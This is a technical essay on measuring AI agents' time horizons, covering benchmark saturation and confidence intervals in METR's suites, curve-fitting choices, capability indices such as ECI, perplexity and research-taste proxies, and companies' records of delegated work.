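Automatic scoring lets researchers collect far larger samples, and METR runs each agent on hundreds of tasks. But a task helps locate an agent's horizon only if the agent could realistically either pass or fail it, and the best models now pass most of the tasks in METR's older suites. A benchmark is saturated when its hardest tasks no longer distinguish between the best models.

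On an ordinary benchmark, saturation means scores bunch near the maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can't go much higher. A time horizon has no maximum, so the estimate can keep rising when agents start passing the longest tasks, but its confidence interval gets much wider.

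### Why the interval widens

Suppose a suite has 100 unrelated tasks, 25 each of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, and an agent attempts each task once. For agents with a slope of 0.6, the standard theory of logistic regression gives these approximate intervals:

| True horizon | Success on 16-hour tasks | 95% interval for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 22% | 1.0 to 4.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 40% | 3.2 to 20 hours |
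| 32 hours | 60% | 6.8 to 150 hours |

All three agents attempt the same tasks the same number of times. The intervals differ because of where the horizon lies in relation to the tasks. The variance of the estimated log h is roughly

(1/β²) × [1/W + (log h − m)²/S]

Each task has a weight of p(1 − p), which is largest when the agent has a 50% chance of success and close to zero when it is almost certain to pass or fail. W is the sum of the weights, m is the weighted average of the log task lengths, and S measures the spread of those log lengths around m. A two-hour horizon is in the middle of this suite, so log h equals m and the term divided by S is zero. For the agent with a 32-hour horizon, that term makes up 68% of the variance. At 32 hours, researchers are extending the curve past their data, so a small error in its slope causes a large error in the horizon.

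For example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of 25 hours if its slope is 0.6, but only 10 hours if its slope is 1.2. On 25-hour tasks, it would succeed half the time in the first case and a quarter of the time in the second. A suite with plenty of 25-hour tasks could therefore distinguish the two cases, but one that stops at four hours couldn't.

### The case of Claude Opus 4.6

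TH1.1 was in roughly this position when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The estimated time horizon was 12 hours, and Lee gives its confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite.

Of the 19 tasks in TH1.1 longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once. That count overstates the model's reliability, because an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts. Opus 4.6 had not mastered these tasks, but the five it never solved were too few to show where its ability ended.

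METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, refitting the curve to many randomly resampled copies of the data. For each copy, it draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. Some families come up more than once and others not at all. If a copy omits most of the long tasks that the agent failed, the fitted horizon is very long. A suite with many such tasks would rarely lose most of them at once, so the upper limit of its interval would be much lower.

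METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

The same weakness had appeared earlier at shorter task lengths. The pseudonymous shash42 (2025) pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the original suite had only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. An AI company could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests, even if the model got no better at other software work. METR could fix that by adding two-hour tasks, which is much easier than adding month-long ones.

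### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

With so little data on long tasks, results on very short ones start to affect the estimate. METR's fit maximizes the probability of the observed results, so it heavily penalizes any curve that gives one of those results a probability near zero.

If an agent has a 12-hour horizon, a curve with a slope of 0.6 gives it a 1 in 53 chance of failing a one-minute task. With a slope of 1.2, the chance is about 1 in 2,700. One such failure, perhaps because the agent misread the instructions, is therefore about 50 times less probable under the steeper curve. A few of these failures can push the fit toward a shallow slope, even if the steeper curve matches the rest of the data better. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon rises.

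METR tested how much this mattered by counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. This improved Opus 4.6's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The two new horizons imply a slope of about 0.9 to 1, up from 0.6. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because the others' horizons were further from the length of the suite's longest tasks.

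Leaving out the single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds changed horizons by less than 10%. The failures that affected horizons most were therefore probably on tasks that take people a few minutes.

A mistake in METR's calculations had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included regularization, a penalty on steep slopes meant to stop the model from following noise too closely. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, which is consistent with the drop in Opus 4.6's estimate from 14.5 hours to 12. The penalty had also tended to make weak models' 50% horizons too short, so progress looked slightly faster than it was.

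### Other curves and other tasks

Researchers need a reason to prefer one curve shape over another, because the choice can substantially change the estimated horizon. METR tried 11 alternatives on the same data. One capped the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Another replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Several others, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of 2. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, by as much as 35%.

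To compare the methods, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining tasks and predicted the agent's results on the missing family. The most accurate method gave all models the same slope. In Fithian and Nguyen's tests, a shared slope also did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Going by METR's figures, the shared-slope method would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8.4 hours.

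A shared slope is a sensible way to handle saturation. Older models have horizons well inside the suite, so their results can determine the slope, leaving only the horizon to estimate for the newest model. But the method assumes that success falls off with task length in new models as it did in older ones. And the accuracy tests cover only the task lengths in the suite, so they can't show which curve is right at 167 hours.

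The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the choice of curve. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 and asked that nobody train on them. Removing these tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than about 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

That suggests the model had seen the answers, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no evidence of memorization. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, whose five tasks in TH1.1 are all public. On one of them, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On another, the success rate rose from 25% to 100%. These tasks reward repeatedly improving a program or a model, which Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at. METR's explanation that a few tasks can have a large effect on the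 result is convincing, because the RE-Bench tasks, at eight hours each, are near the long end of the suite, where there are few other results to balance them.

Most of these alternative estimates, from about 7 to 12 hours, are inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. The interval was therefore a better guide to what METR knew than the 12-hour estimate. But it doesn't include the uncertainty from noise in task lengths.

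### From 16 hours to 27

METR posted its notice about the 16-hour limit on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. That limit is a little over half the length of TH1.1's longest task.

Kinniment and colleagues put the longest horizon on TH2 at 27 hours, which is 1.7 times the old limit. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons grow by that factor in less than three months. TH2 may be able to measure longer horizons, since 27 hours is the result for the best public models and not necessarily the suite's limit.

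As a rough guide, if a suite's longest task has to be 1.9 times the horizon, the ratio from TH1.1, measuring a horizon of one work-month requires tasks of 313 hours, or nearly two work-months. The suite would need enough of these tasks that removing any one had little effect on the estimate, and the best agent would have to fail a good share of them.

What researchers can conclude from the 27-hour figure also depends on its confidence interval. On TH1.1, the upper limit was 2.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times for Opus 4.6. Applied to 27 hours, these ratios would give upper limits of 62 and 149 hours. With a limit of 149 hours, researchers could barely rule out that agents had already reached a month-long horizon.

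### Telling 100 hours from 200

Suppose researchers had unlimited month-long tasks, all unrelated and exactly 167 hours long. One model has a horizon of 100 hours and its successor has a horizon of 200 hours, a gap of about 3.6 months at the recent pace. With a slope of 0.6, the older model would succeed on 42.4% of the tasks and the newer one on 52.7%.

The number of tasks each model must attempt is about

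n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. The result is 363 tasks per model. With a slope of 1, the success rates would be 37% and 54%, and 130 tasks would be enough. When one horizon is twice the other and the tasks are of about the same length, n is roughly 131/β², so halving the slope quadruples the number of tasks.

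Under the earlier assumptions about baselines, timing one successful human completion of each of 363 tasks would take about 121,000 hours, or 60 person-years, and cost $12 million. The calculation also assumes that each model attempts different tasks, which would double the cost.

Giving both models the same tasks removes the need for a second set and makes the comparison more precise, because differences in task difficulty affect both models and partly cancel. If the correlation between the two models' results were 0.5, then out of 1,000 tasks both would pass 347, both would fail 396, the newer model alone would pass 180, and the older one alone would pass 77. Researchers would then need only about 180 shared tasks to detect the difference between the models. Sharing tasks would not make the estimate of either model's own horizon more precise, so it would not help researchers tell whether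 that horizon is 100 hours or 200.

Repeated runs of a model on the same task add limited information, because they tend to end the same way. GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon imply a correlation of about 0.67 between two runs, assuming it had an even chance of success on the tasks where its results were mixed. With that correlation, six runs per task would lower the number of tasks needed from 363 to about 262, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 242. The remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, so only adding tasks can reduce it.

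Shorter tasks seem to offer a much larger saving. With a slope of 0.6, the same two models could attempt tasks of other lengths:

| Task length | Success rates of the two models | Tasks per model | Total length of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 82% and 87% | 708 | 5,700 hours |
| 40 hours | 63% and 72% | 417 | 16,700 hours |
| 167 hours | 42% and 53% | 363 | 60,600 hours |

If one model passes 87% of eight-hour tasks and another passes 82%, an assumed curve relating success to task length could turn those pass rates into horizons of 200 and 100 hours. This would take less than a tenth of the work of testing the models on month-scale tasks, but only the pass rates would be measured, and the conversion to horizons would depend entirely on the curve. The gap of five percentage points could also have other causes, such as one model's greater familiarity with a few task families.

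Using only 167-hour tasks has a different drawback, because one success rate can't determine both a horizon and a slope. A 42.4% success rate on those tasks implies a horizon of 100 hours if the slope is 0.6, but 123 hours if it is 1. To estimate both, researchers need tasks on both sides of the horizon. For these two models, lengths from 40 to 500 hours would work well, because the horizons would be near the middle of the suite, where uncertainty about the slope adds little to the interval. The longest tasks would be difficult to include, since 500 hours is three months of work.

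### Showing that a horizon is longer than a month

Showing that a horizon exceeds a month is easier than measuring it. If an agent succeeds on more than 50% of month-long (167-hour) tasks, its horizon is longer than a month, provided that success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers don't need tasks longer than a month, or the slope or shape of the curve relating success to task length.

A very capable agent could pass this test with only a few tasks. Five successes in five tasks would support a month-long horizon as strongly as five failures would count against it. With 20 tasks, the agent would need 15 successes for similarly strong evidence. Each task should count once, however many times the agent attempts it, and the tasks should be a fair sample of the kind of work in question.

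An agent whose horizon is only just over a month will usually fail to show it. The table gives the approximate number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing that the horizon exceeds 167 hours, with a 5% risk of error:

| True horizon | Tasks needed if the slope is 0.6 | Tasks needed if the slope is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 334 hours (2 work-months) | 145 | 55 |
| 668 hours (4 work-months) | 40 | 16 |
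| 1,336 hours (8 work-months) | 18 | 8 |

Smaller suites therefore take longer to confirm that agents have reached a given horizon. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a suite of 40 month-long tasks would probably confirm a month-long horizon about seven months after agents reached it. With 18 tasks, the delay would be nearly 11 months. Decision-makers can weigh the cost of more tasks against the value of finding out earlier.

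Lower bounds can also reveal a trend. Researchers could record when an agent first clearly passed 40 hours, then 80, then 167. Each date would be later than when agents actually reached that horizon, but if the delays were about equal, the time between the dates would still show how fast horizons were growing. The delays would be closer to equal if each length had a similar number of tasks.

Fithian and Nguyen suggest a related way to present results, plotting each model's chance of success at several fixed task lengths against its release date. Their longest fixed length is 16 hours. A line for 40-hour tasks would show progress well before agents reached a 50% success rate, and it would remain informative until they passed nearly all of the tasks. It would require enough 40-hour tasks to measure the success rate directly, but no 80- or 167-hour tasks.

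## Capability indices and tests of component skills

Even with 40-hour tasks, researchers would need hundreds of them to tell a 100-hour horizon from a 200-hour one. A cheaper approach is to measure a proxy, another quantity that can be converted into a time horizon by an assumed relation. Researchers could then estimate whether a model has a month-long horizon without giving it any month-long tasks.

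To convert a proxy score into a time horizon, researchers need models for which they have measured both. The relation between the two must also stay the same for newer models, and AI companies must not train their models to do well on the proxy itself, since that could raise the score without improving the models at long tasks. No proxy can fully meet the first condition for month-long horizons, because the longest horizon anyone has measured on TH2 is 27 hours.

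### How a capability index is built

A capability index is a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates with the formula

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 points. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to raise its score from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose capability is close to its difficulty, and WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

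Fitting all the capabilities and difficulties together lets us compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 73% on benchmark A and 27% on benchmark B, and both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1. X is then 10 points above A's difficulty and 10 points below B's, so B is 20 points harder than A. If model Y scores 50% on B, it is 10 points more capable than X and should score 88% on A, although nobody has tested it there.

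Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit uses no release dates or training budgets, so any trend over time comes from the scores themselves. The fit is least certain at the top of the scale. The newest benchmarks have few good scores, which probably makes them look harder than they are, and the first model to do well on one could be rated too highly.

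Epoch AI has since changed the fitting method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The current scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, in points that have no natural unit. Fithian and Nguyen note that ECI can combine so many benchmarks because it isn't tied to an outside measure such as human time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret.

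METR has its own index, the METR Capability Index (MCI). Kinniment and colleagues describe its modelling method in an appendix to the November update. Anthropic uses AECI, a variant of ECI that also covers models it has not released. METR used AECI in its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, and estimated a recent trend of about 29 points a year.

How much the trend has sped up depends on which models are included in the fit. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer redrew METR's chart with different selections of models. A trend that jumped when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, then rose 1.63 times as fast as before, also matched the data quite well. This matters for extrapolation because a jump adds points only once, while a steeper slope keeps adding them.

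### Converting points into hours

Ho and colleagues matched their capability scores with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models METR had measured and tested it on the rest. On their original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65 instead of 150, the result is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

OpenAI's o3 has a score of 2.51. Multiplying by 3.69 and subtracting 4.58 gives 4.68, and e raised to that power is 108 minutes. METR's own estimate in the 2025 study was 110. Other models fit less closely:

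| Model | Capability score | Converted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

Across the models held back for testing, the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks usually explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 of 38 that had enough models in common with METR's data to test. Predictions from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than using the average horizon for every model. An index therefore seems a better proxy than most of its component benchmarks, even for software work.

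The converted horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in the score (ln 2 divided by 3.69). The ten best models in the 2025 data were within about 0.2 units of one another, so an error of that size could reorder all ten and would change a converted horizon by a factor of about two.

Any errors in METR's human times also affect the conversion. ErnestScribbler considered a shared error of a factor of 2.3, which would shift the score for a given horizon by 0.23 units. That is about five months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured, 0.55 units a year.

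Companies also specialize. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Two models with the same index score can therefore have different horizons on software tasks. If a company trained its models on several of the benchmarks in an index, the horizons converted from their index scores would be too long, and no one could detect the error from the conversion alone.

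### Beyond the longest measured horizon

Under the formula, a 167-hour horizon corresponds to a capability score of 3.74 and a 27-hour horizon to 3.24. If scores rise by 0.55 units a year, models would cover the half unit between them in about 11 months, close to the 9.5 months implied by METR's recent doubling time.

That agreement is little evidence that the conversion still works for horizons of a month. Ho and colleagues chose their test models at random, so most of them had horizons between those of models used in the fit. A stricter test would be to fit the line only to models with short horizons and use it to predict the longest horizons. Researchers could run this test now with horizons from TH2.

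Small errors in the slope also have larger effects outside the data. If the line passes exactly through o3's result but its true slope is 10% lower or higher than 3.69, GPT-5's converted horizon would range from 172 to 191 minutes. For a model with a score of 3.74, the range would be 107 to 265 hours.

The relation might also stop being a straight line if, as Fithian warns, difficulty for AI rises faster or more slowly with human time on longer tasks. Such a bend would change the conversion even if the index continued to measure general ability perfectly:

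| How fast difficulty rises beyond 27 hours | Score for a 167-hour horizon | Time to get there from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast as before | 3.49 | 5 months |
| As fast as before | 3.74 | 11 months |
| Twice as fast as before | 4.23 | 22 months |

All three rows fit the existing measurements equally well. Only tasks longer than 27 hours could distinguish them, and a proxy is supposed to make such tasks unnecessary. Even a few dozen measured tasks of 40 to 80 hours would show whether the line had started to bend.

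Ho and colleagues made an admittedly naive extrapolation, which gave a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, since their formula turns the forecast score of about 4.4 into 1,900 hours, which is 11 such weeks but 48 working weeks. If so, the forecast horizon is about 17 months of full-time work, rather than four.

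Evidence from real work is another reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that 80% horizons converted from ECI are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

### When perplexity and the indices disagreed

In November 2026 a different proxy pointed to a sudden acceleration that the indices did not show. OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

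log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of log p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. The size of the change depends on how one fits the trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll,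 2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times.

ECI and MCI showed no break at that time. Kinniment, Shetty and their colleague Brian Goodrich offered a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December. According to Techkoll's account of the note, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Using those tokens better can raise benchmark scores even when log-perplexity hardly changes. The balance between these two abilities has varied among OpenAI's models over time, and models can use output tokens flexibly in both indices. METR describes such notes as unfinished work, less reviewed than its research reports.

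The explanation is plausible because the two abilities come largely from different stages of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan also writes that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities, as measured by ECI and other means, with almost no change in loss.

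But it has to explain why the indices stayed on trend when prediction improved so much faster. Suppose a company's models gain 15 index points a year, 2 from better prediction and 13 from better use of tokens. If the gain from prediction grew sevenfold, to 14 points, the total would stay at 15 only if the gain from token use fell from 13 points to 1. If better prediction had supplied only half a point, the same sevenfold increase would raise the total from 15 to 18, and noise in a few months of scores could easily hide that. The second case seems more likely, and it would mean that log-perplexity had been a poor proxy for benchmark performance.

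Researchers could test METR's explanation by giving OpenAI's older and newer models the same benchmarks with a small, fixed number of output tokens. If the explanation is right, those scores should show a break in early 2026 that the ordinary scores don't.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling steadily while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. The two companies used different data, so their curves aren't directly comparable.

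On TH1.1, time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Someone who used loss as a proxy and assumed that horizons grew in step with falling loss would have concluded that they now doubled every 18 days and would get from 27 hours to a work-month in seven weeks. METR instead measured a doubling time of 3.6 months. Without measured horizons, researchers would have had no way to choose between two proxies with very different implications.

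Even when a proxy and the horizon both speed up, how long the change will last depends partly on its cause, which an index does not show. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist separates the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later, and not from AI speeding up Anthropic's research. If so, the acceleration could be a single step, whereas an acceleration caused by AI speeding up research could continue to build on itself.

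### Measuring one research skill on its own

Another kind of proxy tests a single skill that long projects require. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures experimental research taste, defined as how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. Its eight tasks cover AI research problems such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models.

The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher can't gain an advantage by programming well. Each run has 40 hours on one H100 (a chip for training AI) and 120 hours of calendar time.

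Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to do the Researcher's job with the same Coder and limits, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. An attempt cost $9,123 on average and the experts earned $119 an hour, so the average attempt took at most 77 hours of paid work, or nearly half a work-month. TasteVal is one of the few benchmarks with human attempts close to that length.

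The main result is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that the model reaches in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost $282 on average. Multipliers doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every 3 months since.

When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores from the same runs, ignoring how much computing each run had used, performance doubled much more slowly, every 14.6 months, with no significant break. The two measures can differ because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose a score rises by 0.1 each time the computing doubles, and an expert ends at 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.1 after 40. It is twice as efficient, but its result is only 10% better.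 Converting TasteVal results into time horizons would require choosing between these measures, which could give very different answers.

The relation between TasteVal and ECI has not been stable either. The compute multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2, in December 2025, and with every 4.6 points afterward. A gain of 20 points would have multiplied it by 2.4 under the old relation and by 20 under the new one. A conversion fitted to the earlier models would have badly underestimated the later models' multipliers, although both quantities come from tests of the same models.

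### Do separate skills add up to a finished project?

Separating the Researcher from the Coder seems to have distorted the results very little. When Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs, its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 under the split. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so a moderate difference is still possible. The comparison also paired a strong programmer with a copy of itself. A model that is weaker at programming would presumably do much worse alone than with Opus 4.8 writing its code.

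Having a clear score for each attempt made more difference. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function, so models had to find their own ways to measure progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts in the baseline could see their scores. Still, a month-long research project rarely comes with a reliable score, so results on the normal version of TasteVal probably overstate how well models would do on one.

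The transcripts show habits that would matter over a month. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. In a long project, one lucky result could send weeks of later work in the wrong direction. But newer models are better at making progress late in a run. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their chosen solution's score, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

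A gain in one skill also speeds up only part of a project. If experiments take half of a project's time, cutting the computing they need by a factor of 2.3 makes the project 1.4 times as fast. Even if the experiments took no time, the project would be only twice as fast.

Separate tests of component skills only partly determine how often an agent will succeed at a whole project. Suppose a month-long project requires planning, programming and judging results, and an agent does these well enough 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If failures are independent, the agent succeeds at all three 50% of the time. If the failures tend to fall on the same projects, it could succeed as often as 70% of the time, and if they always fall on different projects, only 40%. With a slope of 0.6, success rates of 70% and 40% correspond to 50% horizons of 686 hours and 85 hours. Even perfect measurements of all three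 skills would therefore leave an eightfold range in the agent's estimated horizon.

Even that range assumes that the skills work the same way in a long project as in a separate test. An agent that plans well at the start may plan badly after two weeks, when it has only summaries of most of its early work. It could also do better than the separate scores suggest, for example if it notices a programming mistake while judging the results and goes back to fix it.

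Tests of component skills are more useful for finding what holds an agent back. In the example, the agent can't succeed on more than 70% of projects unless it gets better at judging results, however good its planning and programming are. If it judged them well enough only 20% of the time and had no way to recover from mistakes, researchers could conclude without running any such projects that its horizon on them was below a month.

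## Records of real work as a substitute for benchmarks

Capability indices and component tests can only suggest how agents would do on long projects. AI companies have more direct evidence, because their own staff give agents real work every day. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes the unit of knowledge work changing from short chatbot exchanges to long delegated tasks. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. The agents were doing tasks that researchers wanted done, rather than tasks invented for a test.

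Records of real work take little effort to obtain because they already exist, but nobody collected them to measure a time horizon. Employees choose which tasks to delegate, and someone has to work out afterward where each task began, how long a person would have needed, and whether the agent succeeded.

### Success rates on delegated tasks

OpenAI uses an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts other agents' sessions, to decide whether a task succeeded. Tasks are grouped by how long a person would take, which is also an estimate. The September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 30 failed and 30 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

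EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results of OpenAI's November follow-up, which used an updated method. Agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

Two bands are just enough to fit METR's logistic curve. Treat each band as if all its tasks had the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. The second length is twice the first, so the slope is

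β = [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))]/ln 2

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the shorter and longer bands. For October this gives (−0.16 + 0.62)/0.69 = 0.66, close to the slope of 0.6 used for METR's tasks. The horizons follow from the formulas given earlier:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2- to 4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4- to 8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Slope | 1.0 | 0.66 |
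| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are sensitive to small errors because they describe tasks much shorter than those in either band. If the 35% were 33% or 37%, October's 80% horizon would be 24 or 10 minutes, but the 50% horizon would still be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours.

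OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't measure changes in ability alone. The effect could be large, because success varies widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If 60% of tasks were monitoring and 40% were coding of this kind, the overall success rate would be 57%. Reversing the proportions would lower it to 47%, even if the agents hadn't changed.

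People also have good reason to delegate tasks that an agent will probably fail. If describing a three-hour task and checking the result takes 25 minutes, delegating it saves time on average whenever the agent has more than a 14% chance of success. A researcher who understands this will give agents many tasks they are likely to fail, and their success rate will look poor even though they are useful. Other researchers may delegate only what they are confident an agent can do, which makes the success rate look high.

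Requiring the agent to work unaided also lowers its success rate. In the September analysis, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If that were also true in October, a 35% unaided success rate would correspond to at least 70% with human intervention allowed. This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction, so the announcement doesn't imply a 50% horizon of several days.

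Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its tests, includes data on the company's own use of agents. Naam's comparison with that card implies an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but is not significantly accelerating the research from end to end.

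### Time savings estimated from transcripts

Transcripts can also show how much time agents save. In February 2026 METR published an exploratory analysis that used coding agents' transcripts for this purpose. METR was looking for alternatives to its randomized trials, which had become unreliable partly because developers didn't want to work without AI.

An analysis like this needs two numbers for each session: the time a person would have taken without AI and the time the person actually spent. Neither is in the transcript. A model can estimate the time without AI from the work done, but the time actually spent is hard to recover when someone runs several agents at once. If a developer divides an hour among four agents, each transcript may span the full hour, and adding them up would give four hours instead of one. Counting only typing time would give too low a total, because it leaves out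 time spent reading the results.

Even accurate estimates apply only to the work people gave to agents. Suppose a developer spends two hours of an eight-hour day directing agents, which do work that would have taken 12 hours by hand. That work goes six times faster, but the other six hours are unchanged, so the day yields 18 hours' worth of work, or 2.25 times the usual amount. If the developer would never have bothered to do half of the agents' work by hand, and we count that half as worthless, the day yields only 1.5 times the usual amount.

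None of these figures is a time horizon, because a sixfold saving could come from one 12-hour task or from 72 ten-minute ones. For measuring time horizons, transcripts are more useful as a source of individual tasks, each with an estimated length and an outcome, which researchers could analyze the same way as OpenAI's.

### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic publishes a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development work led by its model Claude. In September 2026 it estimated that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

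A share like this can rise without AI taking over anything that people used to do. If people at a company lead 100 projects and Claude leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted, Claude's share is 26%, but people still lead as many projects as before. The share also depends on whether projects are weighted by length. If Claude led 26 one-day projects and people led 74 ten-day projects, Claude's share would be 26% by number but only 3% by working time. The share can't be placed on METR's curve because it doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds at the projects it leads.

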